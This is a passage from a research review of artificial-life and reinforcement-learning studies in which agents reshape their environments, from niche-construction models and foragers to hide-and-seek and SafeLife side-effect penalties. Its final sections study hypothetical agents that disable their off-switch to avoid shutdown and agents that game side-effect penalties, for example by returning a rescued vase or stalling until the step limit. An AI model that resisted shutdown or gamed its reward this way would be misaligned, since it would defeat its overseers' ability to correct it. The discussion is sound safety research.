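In most runs with 100 niches and global selection, the population moved steadily towards one end of the world. The agents started out spread across all the niches, but competition soon confined them to a narrow strip. In one run, they began raising the state of a middle niche around generation 50. They then moved north, reached the last niche around generation 150 and stayed there, alternating between positive and negative construction. The population moved north like this in four of the ten trials and south in another five. Populations that could not alter their niches stayed near the centre.

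Nisioti and Moulin-Frier think this begins by chance. When all the agents compete in the same few niches, their changes add up to a small push in one direction. Agents whose preferences shift the same way have an advantage, and the shift also suits them to the next niche. They move there and push in the same direction again. Each agent has to keep adapting to what the others do, as in an arms race, although none of them gains from reaching the last niche.

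The population changes each niche it passes through, but the changes fade after it leaves, so they don't accumulate over the 150 generations. The population stops moving because the row of niches ends. Agents at the northern edge could in principle have kept raising the state of the last niche, but Nisioti and Moulin-Frier believe the agents' mutation rate had become too low for their preferences to keep up.

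### Populations that ruin a niche, leave and return

In another run with global selection, the agents lowered the state of their strip more and more strongly until they could no longer live there. They had remained plastic, so they could move to the niches just north and south without any genetic change, and they did. They made those niches uninhabitable too, but by then the first strip had recovered, so they moved back and the cycle began again.

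The population repeated this cycle many times, and the environment showed no lasting trend. The population died out when some agents began to raise the state of their niche instead, because the mutation rate was too low for the others to adapt. Agents that had long coped with a familiar kind of damage were still vulnerable to a change in the opposite direction.

Under local selection, populations tended to raise the state of northern niches and lower that of southern ones, although the direction often switched in individual niches. Agents living in the same niche changed it by similar amounts, with a variance about 100 times smaller than under global selection. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute this to coordination. Shared ancestry could have the same effect, since each niche holds only about ten agents and parents are selected separately for each niche. Construction also made the niches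 more different from one another and increased genetic diversity. Populations evolved higher mutation rates than those without construction, while under global selection they became more plastic instead.

In the previous model, a ruined niche recovers if the agents stay away. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (Champagnat, Fritsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which recovery depends on another species. A variable $e$ between 0 and 1 describes the environment. Species 1 reproduces at a rate $e$ and lowers $e$, while species 2 reproduces at a rate $1-e$ and raises $e$. Each species therefore makes the environment worse for itself and better for the other.

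While species 1 dominates, the environment follows

$$e(t) = e_0\, e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $e_0$ is its starting value and $\lambda$ is the speed of environmental change. Species 2 begins to increase when $e(t)$ falls below $1/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the strength of competition between the species compared with competition within each. Until then it keeps shrinking, so it has to start with enough members to survive the wait.

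Champagnat and colleagues give an example with $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and $e_0 = 0.6$, in which species 2 can grow only when $e$ is below one third. In a community whose size is of order $K$, species 2 survives if it starts with more than about $K^{0.2122}$ members, which is about 19 individuals when $K$ is one million. The exact threshold applies only to extremely large populations, and in smaller ones chance can decide the outcome.

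If species 2 survives in this example, it eventually takes over and starts restoring the resource that species 1 needs, and the two species continue to alternate. If species 1 drives species 2 extinct, species 1 later dies out as well, because it keeps using up its own resource and only species 2 could restore it.

### What the sham control in Genesis can show

In all of these models, changes to the habitat affect how well organisms survive or reproduce. In *Genesis*, however, the changes may not have affected the agents at all. Complexity did not grow in agents that secreted a chemical, or in a sham group that used up resources to secrete but released no chemical. Sharma (2026) therefore concluded in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* that niche construction was not enough to raise complexity in agents whose genomes use a fixed set of instructions.

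That conclusion follows only if the secreted chemical can affect the agents. Each of the 512 agents chooses whether to move, secrete or do nothing based on what it senses. Sharma lists these inputs as the agent's own energy and the concentrations of two background chemicals in the surrounding three-by-three block of cells, but doesn't list the secreted chemical. The equations for the background chemicals don't include the secreted chemical either, so agents could not have detected it indirectly through them.

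If the description is complete, agents in the real group had no more information than those in the sham group, and their surroundings were no better or worse for survival. Both groups should therefore give the same result, however strongly niche construction affects evolution in other worlds. The experiment shows that using resources to make a change they cannot perceive does not by itself make agents more complex. Adding the secreted chemical to the agents' inputs in both groups would test what happens when they can perceive the change, and would make the sham control much more informative.

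Genesis also includes a routine that removes overly dominant lineages and brings back archived genotypes when novelty falls too low. This would complicate any study of displacement, because a successful type cannot permanently displace the others the way a new parasite could in Tierra. Without the routine, more than 90% of runs in the earlier experiment failed to sustain evolutionary activity, compared with 41.7% with it.

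Sharma later replaced the fixed set of genetic instructions with neural networks that could grow. In a version where environments evolved alongside the agents, the networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations. When Sharma capped them at 52 nodes, behaviour stopped becoming more varied at generation 1,200 and only three species remained, compared with 12 in the uncapped run. These comparisons come from a single random seed. The networks also worked about as well after losing up to 80% of their connections. Sharma takes this as evidence that their abilities were spread across the whole network, but it could also mean that many connections were redundant. Sharma doesn't report that the agents built the changing environments themselves, so the growth is not evidence of niche construction.

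## Foragers and terraformers in worlds that are never reset

In the niche models, organisms had a gene for improving or degrading their habitat. Agents with neural networks can alter their surroundings without such a gene, just by eating, travelling and dying. These effects may each be tiny and can take tens of thousands of steps to add up. Most researchers who train such agents reset the world long before then.

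Suppose foragers eat slightly faster than their food regrows, so the supply falls by 0.001% of its starting level at each step. After 100,000 steps, nothing is left. If the experimenter restores the world every 1,000 steps, the supply never falls below 99%, and the same foragers look harmless.

Resets also affect which behaviour evolves. An agent that strips its surroundings near the end of an episode loses nothing, because the next generation starts with a full supply. Restraint is therefore favoured only if it benefits the agent within the episode. Researchers accept this because resets make training easier and let them evaluate every candidate for the same amount of time.

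### Food that spreads from food

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, simulated foragers for a million steps without resetting the world or its population. The agents receive no reward. Each has a small neural network with 2,445 parameters and some memory of earlier steps. An agent sees the 15-by-15 square of cells around it and can move to an adjacent cell or stay put. It automatically eats any food in its cell, so it can leave food uneaten only by keeping off it.

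The paper mentions thousands of agents, but in its settings the population starts at 330 and is capped at 1,000. Hamon's doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes the experiment, refers to hundreds of agents.

Food grows on a grid of 400 by 200 cells. At each step, an empty cell gains food with probability

$$p = 0.002\,n\,c(x) + 0.00005, \qquad c(x) = \frac{200^x + 1}{201}.$$

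Here $n$ is 1 if there is food in an adjacent cell and 0 if there isn't, and $x$ runs from 0 at the poor edge of the map to 1 at the fertile edge. The first term describes food spreading from cell to cell. The second describes food that appears without any source nearby. On average, an empty cell therefore waits this long for food:

| Position on the map | Steps, next to food | Steps, no food nearby |
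|---|---|---|
| Poor edge ($x=0$) | 14,300 | 20,000 |
| Middle ($x=0.5$) | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Fertile edge ($x=1$) | 490 | 20,000 |

An agent uses 0.025 units of energy per step and gains one unit from each item of food, so it needs to eat once every 40 steps. At the fertile edge, about 12 empty cells bordering a patch of food produce food at that rate. In the middle of the map, it takes about 125 such cells. An agent near the fertile edge could therefore live beside a small patch and eat only the new growth, but elsewhere it would probably do better by travelling.

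An agent is born with three units of energy, the most it can hold, so eating when full gains it nothing. If its energy stays above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces a child on its own cell. The child gets a slightly altered copy of its parent's network, and the parent can have more children later. An agent dies after 200 steps below the threshold or when it is more than 650 steps old. A newborn that finds no food uses up its energy in 120 steps, so it has to eat at least once before it can reproduce.

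### A boom followed by scarcity

Food and agents can both multiply exponentially, so Hamon and colleagues had to tune the settings to find a stable world. Even then, three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. Five runs are too few to show how common collapse is, since a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95% would fit the result. The researchers analysed one surviving run in detail and described the other more briefly, so their findings about restraint come from worlds that avoided collapse.

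At first, the surviving population grew quickly on plentiful food. Most agents moved a lot, which worked well when there was food in every direction. The population then began to level off while food kept declining. By the time the decline stopped, agents had stripped all but a few patches of the map. Agents were living longer by then, even though food was scarcer. On a shorter timescale, food and population rose and fell in the kind of predator-prey cycles that Ray saw in Tierra.

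From about step 200,000, it became common for agents to stay close to a patch of food and wait for it to spread. Others continued to travel in mostly straight lines, eating whatever they came across. The two types coexisted for the rest of the run. Hamon and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in a similar world, where agents reproduced according to a fitness score and one strategy took over. The types may have coexisted for the same reason that specialists do in Avida, since travellers could live on scattered food while the others depended on patches.

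In the other surviving run, agents destroyed the patches. Nearly all the agents were travellers, and ones that stayed in one place appeared only briefly, perhaps when a patch had gone unnoticed long enough to grow. If that explanation is right, the travellers displaced the restrained foragers by making their habitat unusable, without attacking them.

That population survived because food could still appear on bare ground. With 80,000 cells, the second term of the growth rule produces about four items per step, enough to cover the energy use of about 160 agents. More agents than that could stay alive, because newborns start with free energy and agents can last 200 steps below the threshold. The researchers had let food appear on bare ground partly because resources that disappear too easily cause problems in a world without resets. The damage levelled off at least partly because of that choice.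 Without it, a population that ate the last patch would have starved.

### How restrained were the restrained foragers?

Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the run they had analysed in detail and tested each one alone in small worlds with low, medium or high amounts of food. Neither food nor agents could reproduce in these worlds. They divided time into 20-step periods. Among the periods when an agent had food in view, they measured greediness as the share in which it ate at least once.

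Nine of the 50 agents were significantly greedier when food was scarce than when it was abundant. An agent that eats whenever it can should do the opposite, since abundant food is easier to reach. The food in these tests couldn't grow back, so the agents gained nothing from waiting and were presumably following a habit that evolved in the larger world. Testing 50 agents at the 5% level should produce no more than two or three such results by chance, so the pattern is probably real, though one or two of the nine may not have been restraining themselves when food was abundant.

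When the researchers allowed agents to reproduce in the high-food test, each individual ate more on average. They interpret this as restrained foragers becoming greedier when competitors appeared. However, the average covers all 50 agents tested, most of which had shown no restraint, so we can't tell from it whose behaviour changed. The researchers also saw groups slow down again after the initial rush, with members spreading out and staying near food without eating it. This suggests restraint can return after competitors arrive, but they didn't measure how often it did.

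### Who eats the food that an agent leaves

Restraint is hard to explain if a neighbour can eat whatever an agent leaves. Hamon suggests that it evolved because it preserved food for the agent's offspring, which start life on the same cell. Hamilton's rule, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, states when a costly act of this kind should spread:

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the actor, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient, and $r$ is how closely they are related. Suppose that an item of food, if left alone, leads to three later meals. An agent that leaves it gives up one meal, so its restraint pays if more than a third of the later meals go to itself or to its nearly identical offspring.

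*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this idea in another world without resets. Agents could give food to a neighbour, which used up their own energy and did nothing for their own survival. The researchers made life harder for infants in several ways and ran each setting 20 times, for 500,000 steps per run. Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more, when being fed lengthened an infant's life more. The size of that benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, measured on a logarithmic scale.

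When newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents, the relationship became much weaker. Preventing agents from recognising their offspring weakened it less. Living near relatives therefore mattered more than knowing who they were. This makes Hamon's explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because food in this world appeared at the same rate everywhere. Agents could not reduce future food growth by eating too much, so they had nothing to gain from restraint.

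*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth, 2026) compares worlds in which restraint could benefit those nearby with worlds in which it could not. The agents represent members of human cultures and inherit simple rules instead of neural networks. A restrained agent never harvests more than the maximum sustainable yield, while an unrestrained one takes as much as it physically can. Other inherited rules determine whether agents defend their territory, whom they allow to share their resource, and whether they exclude neighbours who take too much.

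When every agent drew on one global resource, the resource and the population always collapsed. Restrained agents persisted when each agent harvested only from its own patch and the eight around it. Unrestrained agents still had the advantage within a group, but groups with more restraint did better than groups with less. Restrained groups had no such advantage with a global resource, because everyone shared the food they saved. The food in Hamon's 2023 world was also local, although its agents had no rules for excluding greedy neighbours.

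### Agents that can rework the land

Foragers change their world mainly by removing things from it. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) lets evolving agents change their terrain more directly. Each cell of the terrain has a store of energy, a rate at which it gains more, and a set amount of energy that each action there uses. Agents can use energy to change these properties. They also need energy to live and reproduce, and each child inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network.

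Left alone, the terrain drifts back to a base state, which itself changes slowly. Cells that can hold more energy revert faster, so the best land needs the most upkeep, while changes to poor land last longer. In the decay equation from the beginning of the report, $k$ would be largest for the cells that can hold the most energy.

The world also contains robots, which don't evolve, reproduce or use energy. They act several times for every step an agent takes. A robot treats a message from an agent as a new program, so agents can put robots to work. Lu and colleagues programmed some robots by hand to show what was possible. One group of robots made a large strip of land more fertile, and another robot pushed agents from place to place. Lu and colleagues also proved that robots could carry out any computation, given an infinitely large world. The evolved agents, however, used robots in much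 simpler ways.

In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the terrain was effectively random at first. The agents then created diagonal stripes of food-producing land and travelled along them, a pattern the researchers call a diagonal bridge. Energy use jumped sharply when the bridge appeared. Robots moved along the same stripes, and their efforts to make the land more fertile peaked at about the same time. Later the bridge collapsed, and energy use fell.

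The bridge is the clearest case so far of evolved agents reshaping terrain in a way that others could then use. It isn't clear why the bridge failed. The agents or robots may have stopped maintaining it, the base terrain may have shifted, or mutations may have changed how the agents behaved. It is also unclear how much the robots contributed, because they could have been following the agents onto land that was already productive.

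Lu and colleagues then varied the number of agents. Energy use stayed fairly steady in runs with fewer than 256 agents, which seems inconsistent with the large jump they describe in the run with 128. With 256 agents, energy use rose and fell sharply, and they found that the agents were exhausting their main source of food. The land's average fertility also declined, whereas it stayed roughly constant with fewer agents. The number of living agents dropped noticeably along with energy use, but the population never died out.

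These results suggest that a larger population can damage land that a smaller one leaves intact. If the map stayed the same size, though, the runs with 256 agents were also more crowded, and crowding could be the cause. In most settings, the population was at its maximum size for most of the run. This cap hides one possible effect of terraforming, because a population at its maximum can't grow even if agents make the land more fertile and produce extra food.

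Lu and colleagues leave disabling parts of the simulation, such as communication, to future work. They also warn that results can "vary wildly" with the starting conditions. Repeated runs without robots would show whether agents could build a bridge alone, and runs in which the terrain didn't revert would show whether the bridge collapsed for lack of upkeep. JaxLife shows that evolved agents can restructure their land on a large scale, but without such comparisons it doesn't show how often they do so or what makes the changes last.

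### When deaths move the food supply

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, built a much larger world that has no rewards and can hold more than 60,000 agents. They ran most experiments for two million steps or until the population died out. Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. Total biomass never changes, and biomass moves only when an agent carries it. When an agent dies, its biomass stays in the cell where it died.

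In a world that is half sea and half beach, this can slowly destroy a population. Agents that wander ashore often can't find their way back and die on land. Let $B$ be the total biomass, $L$ the amount lying on land, and $b$ the amount that each agent needs. The number of agents that can live in the sea is then at most

$$N_{\max} = \frac{B-L}{b}.$$

When an agent from the sea dies on land, it adds at least $b$ to $L$. This leaves room for one fewer agent until another brings the biomass back, because no regrowth or drift undoes the change.

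In one run on a 256-by-256 grid, the agents had no sense of direction. The population in the sea grew rapidly at first. By step 50,000, the uneaten biomass on land had nearly doubled, and by step 125,000, almost all the biomass was there. The last agent died at about step 185,000, although the world still contained all the material the population had started with.

When Bejjani and colleagues gave agents a compass, the same decline began, but some agents evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the sea. In one run these "miners" appeared at around step 150,000 and cleared the beach within another 50,000 steps. The population then remained largely stable to the end. The researchers counted mining whenever the biomass on land fell at least 10% from its peak. They ran four trials for each combination of world size and compass:

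| Side of the grid | Extinct, no compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, compass | Mining, compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 64 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

A further analysis covered 192 runs in worlds of two sizes. The extinction rate was about 25 times as high in the 128-by-128 worlds as in the 512-by-512 worlds. Mining evolved about six times as readily in the larger worlds. Bejjani and colleagues explain that a large population is less likely to fall to zero by chance and also produces more mutations, so it has more chances to evolve the ability to return.

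Bejjani and colleagues enlarged the map along with the starting population, so their larger populations weren't more crowded at the start. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict JaxLife, where the largest population did the most damage.

Extinction also took much longer in larger worlds. Without a compass, populations lasted on average about 66,000 steps on the 128-by-128 grid, 146,000 on the 256-by-256 grid and 845,000 on the 512-by-512 grid. If the runs had ended after 250,000 steps, all four of the 512-by-512 populations would have seemed to survive. The populations in the three largest worlds that had neither a compass nor mining may also have been declining too slowly to die out within two million steps.

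The shape of the land also affected survival. On a 512-by-512 grid, agents with a compass survived in all four island worlds but died out in two of the four worlds built around a lake. An agent on an island can reach water by walking straight east or west, but no rule that simple works around a lake.

Mining didn't always restore the world permanently. In a large beach world, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach after miners had cleared it, and local groups evolved to mine it. On an island, agents began to die inland again once mining became difficult, and the biomass they left attracted later miners. So the population could reverse its own damage only while some agents could make the return journey.

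Bejjani and colleagues also studied an all-water world where agents could kill others in front of them. On a 512-by-512 grid, populations that could see averaged 16,345 agents, compared with 7,323 for blind ones. The sighted agents attacked about a third as often but killed about twice as many agents per attack. Sight also helped them find food, which probably explains their larger populations. Agents killed in the water leave their biomass where others can reach it, whereas agents in the beach world could starve the whole population without attacking anyone, by dying where others couldn't reach their biomass.

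### Farming between resets

In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) went back to resetting the world, this time with agents that learn from rewards. Each episode lasts 1,024 steps, or about 25 cycles of summer and winter, which is long enough for a field to grow. Three kinds of plant live on a 30-by-30 grid: a nutritious crop, a worthless weed that outcompetes it, and a wild plant that appears at random and provides a little food. In early results reported in Hamon's thesis, the crop almost disappears if no agents intervene.

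Groups of four agents learned to make room for the crop by removing the weeds around it in summer, and to spread water and crop seeds in winter. They moved less and largely stopped eating wild plants. The crop became much more common during an episode.

The agents learned to farm only when wild food was scarce and they gave enough weight to future rewards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a setting called the discount factor. A harvest ten seasonal cycles away keeps about 67% of its value with $\gamma = 0.999$ but about 2% with $\gamma = 0.99$, so at the lower setting early work on a field is hardly worthwhile.

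Groups of more than about five agents didn't learn to farm, because some ate the crop without helping to grow it. When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, the limit rose to about ten, so resetting positions affected the outcome. Hamon and colleagues then let successful agents produce copies that inherited what their parents had learned. Farming spread, even though free-riders could reproduce in the same way, and the population grew towards its cap of 32.

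Farming also persisted after the researchers made wild food abundant again. They describe the shift to farming as effectively irreversible and attribute this to feedback between the population, the environment and the food supply. But every episode began with a new grid, so farming must have carried over through the agents' neural networks rather than the fields. A simpler explanation is that farming was the better strategy all along. In the thesis, Hamon notes that farming could have outperformed foraging even where wild food was plentiful, but agents that foraged successfully didn't discover it. Once they had learned to farm, they had little reason to stop. The researchers' simplified mathematical model, which involves no learning, does allow a return to foraging, but only when wild food becomes considerably more abundant than it was when farming began.

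## Trained agents that rearrange objects: hide-and-seek and SafeLife

The agents that learned to farm did so through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts its neural network to favour those that lead to more reward. The designer decides what earns reward, whereas a program in a world like Tierra only has to survive and copy itself.

A reward usually depends on only a small part of an agent's surroundings. Two projects from 2019 show how agents can change the rest. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, agents learned to lock away objects that their opponents could have used. In SafeLife, agents with simple tasks wrecked patterns unrelated to those tasks.

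### The rules of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had teams of one to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. Each game had three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move around, drag objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

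A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area, but moving boxes or ramps didn't directly affect their reward.

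The agents started with no knowledge of the game and learned by playing against themselves. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers drag ramps to the shelters and climb in |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building |
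| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
| Later still | Hiders also lock every box they aren't using |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when hiders locked the ramps. Agents could surf because the simulator let them propel themselves without touching the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, grab it and move with it.

### Taking away what opponents could use

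Hiders locked ramps because seekers could use them to get into shelters. Locking a ramp earned no reward in itself, but a reward for staying out of sight was enough to teach hiders to do it. In a simpler version where agents couldn't lock ramps, hiders dragged the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

In another variant, hiders lost points whenever seekers ate food scattered around the middle of the room. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This kept the seekers out of almost the whole room, although the reward depended only on food.

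How much agents rearranged objects also depended on what they were rewarded for. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' positions counted towards novelty, but much less when details such as rotation and speed also counted.

The reward scheme and a shortage of time limited how much the hiders changed their world. Once they were all out of sight, locking more objects earned them nothing, and they could score at most 144 points per game. Teams of one or two often couldn't lock all the boxes during the preparation phase, which probably explains why the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to defend against surfing.

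The end of the game was the main limit on how long the agents' changes lasted. Each new game had a new layout, so no shelter lasted longer than 240 steps, and agents carried over only what their neural networks had learned. Locks did not expire during a game, so if one had continued indefinitely, the ramps would have stayed locked until the hiders released them.

Baker and colleagues think the game probably allows no more than these six strategies. When they removed the walls and fixed the number of agents, the boxes and the starting positions, only two appeared.

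### Later versions of the game

Other researchers have since reproduced part of the sequence. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) reports four stages, including shelter building and ramp use, in a small version with one box and one ramp. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, got flying agents to build shelters, but they rewarded hiders for blocking doors and windows, so their experiment can't show that agents learn to use objects without being rewarded for it. They also compare their 2.3 million training steps with 25 million for OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI's figure counts whole games.

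*AgentGarten* (2026) describes hide-and-seek between agents built on foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on broad data. After each round, the agents wrote down what they had learned in "playbooks" for later agents to use. The agents were using ramps and building shelters within a handful of games, far less practice than OpenAI's agents needed. But they already had some idea of what ramps and shelters are for, so the comparison isn't a fair measure of how fast each learns.

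### How a simple task damages a SafeLife level

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) studied side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. They built their levels on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which every cell is alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours.

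Under these rules, a small change can have large effects. A row of three living cells, left alone in open space, flips between horizontal and vertical forever. If an agent removes any one of them, the other two die at the next step. If it adds a cell beside the middle of the row, the pattern grows into four separate rows of three after nine steps. SafeLife freezes the cells next to the agent, so these changes begin once the agent has moved away.

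The agent's task is either to remove red cells, for one point each, or to create living cells in blue areas, for three points each. It gets one more point for reaching the exit. Levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the score, and some have "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells at random. Yellow patterns soon grow back if an agent walks through them, but green ones may never recover. An agent that maximizes only its score has no reason to avoid green patterns on the shortest route.

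Agents that Wainwright and Eckersley trained on the task reward alone did a lot of damage. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their task. After that, the agents got better at the task without becoming any safer.

### Comparing the world with one the agent left alone

To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a second copy of the level in which the agent does nothing, for as many steps as the agent took in the first. Spawners make the state at any single step partly random, so the researchers then run both copies for another 1,000 steps and record how often each cell is green. The score is the smallest total penalty for turning one set of frequencies into the other by moving, creating or destroying green cells. The penalty for moving a cell $d$ squares is $\tanh(d/5)$, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten. The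 penalty for creating or destroying a cell is 1.

They used this score only for testing. Agents trained on it would have learned to protect green cells but not to avoid side effects in general.

The SafeLife paper tried to reduce side effects with a simple penalty. It subtracted reward for every cell that differed from the start of the level and gave the reward back if the agent restored the cell. The results below come from levels with spawners where the agent had to remove red cells. The side-effect scores are fractions of the maximum possible, and a yellow score of about 0.1 is noise.

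| Penalty per changed cell | Task completed | Average steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With a penalty of 0.5, agents removed nearly all the yellow patterns, because the new cells had not been there at the start. They also stayed almost until the 1,000-step limit, although they could have finished in about 131 steps. The penalty was supposed to limit the agents' effects, but it apparently led them to keep removing cells for as long as the spawners produced more. With a penalty of 1.5, agents did almost no damage but also very little work.

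### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalising changes in what the agent could achieve, instead of changes to individual cells or objects. Breaking a vase interferes with goals that involve it, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals should tend not to break things. The goals can be chosen at random, and designers don't have to list the side effects in advance.

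The method is known as AUP. In the version later tried in SafeLife, the agent's reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. There are $n$ auxiliary goals, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is.

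Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 8 and 4 if the agent does nothing. It can reach a red cell quickly by cutting through a green pattern, which changes these values to 2 and 5. The average change is $(6+1)/2 = 3.5$. Going around the pattern changes them to 7.5 and 4.5, an average of 0.5. The quick route earns a task reward of 1, while the careful route is worth 0.9 because it takes longer. If the agent simply picks the highest total, its choice depends on $\lambda$:

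| $\lambda$ | Cut through | Go around | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0 | Cut through |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0 | Go around |
| 2 | −6 | −0.1 | 0 | Do nothing |

Cutting through raised the value of the second goal from 4 to 5, and the penalty counted that increase too. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent may gain ability by resisting correction. If its designers are about to switch it off, disabling the switch makes nearly every goal easier to achieve, so a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage the agent from doing so.

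### What the penalty did in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used only one auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while moving at random. They compared the results with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
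|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove patterns, easy levels | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% as much | 39% as many |

In levels without spawners, agents penalized for changing cells from their starting state caused fewer side effects than agents trained with AUP, but earned less reward. In levels with spawners, the penalized agents usually earned no reward.

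Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects must always reduce task performance. A penalty can never increase a perfect agent's task reward, because the agent already gets the maximum. But real agents are imperfect, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped theirs learn. The trade-off reappeared when they increased the penalty. At five times the usual maximum for $\lambda$, agents became more cautious, and beyond that they stopped moving.

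These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers tested agents on the levels they had trained on, usually a set of eight, and side effects tended to increase when they used more levels. The benefit also varied, with AUP leaving 28% of the side effects in the main experiment but just over half in a separate set of runs on easy creation levels. The penalty affects only what an agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still cause plenty of damage during training.

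### Which baseline to use

All these methods compare the agent's world with a baseline, and each choice of baseline can encourage strange behaviour. If the baseline is the starting state, the method penalises the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands or new cells from a spawner.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the robot can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt, as agents did in a small simulated version of this task.

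AUP instead compares acting with doing nothing from the current moment on, so the robot has no reason to return the vase. But Wainwright and Eckersley point out that letting go of the wheel would then seem to be a driver's least disruptive choice.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give a subtler example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent opens a door to go to the shops, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty for this when it opens the door. Once it is outside, though, the vase will break if it does nothing, so a penalty based on comparison with doing nothing from that point gives it no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, since the vase in that world is still intact.

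However, the same comparison led the other robot to put its vase back. Both agents undo something they caused. We want the first to close the door, because the open door was a by-product, but the second shouldn't put back the vase it was assigned to save. A do-nothing baseline can't distinguish these cases, so the designer has to specify in some other way which effects are part of the task.

### Effects that appear later

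An agent can also cause harm that takes time to appear. Suppose an agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only auxiliary goal gives it one point for every step it stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch immediately is worth $1/(1-0.996) = 250$ points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1 point, although the agent would lose all 250 points if it were switched off.

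Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent predict what would happen if it did nothing for several more steps. AUP then avoided the side effect in all five of their small test worlds, whereas the agent disabled the switch when they left this prediction out. The SafeLife version uses the simpler one-step comparison. Its discount factor is also only 0.97, so a loss that begins 100 steps later counts for less than 5% of one that begins immediately.

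Some effects appear only after the episode ends. Wainwright and Eckersley would detect many of these because they keep watching both copies of the level for 1,000 steps after the agent stops. The 2020 AUP experiment compared the two worlds only at the final step, so it could miss a green pattern that was still collapsing.

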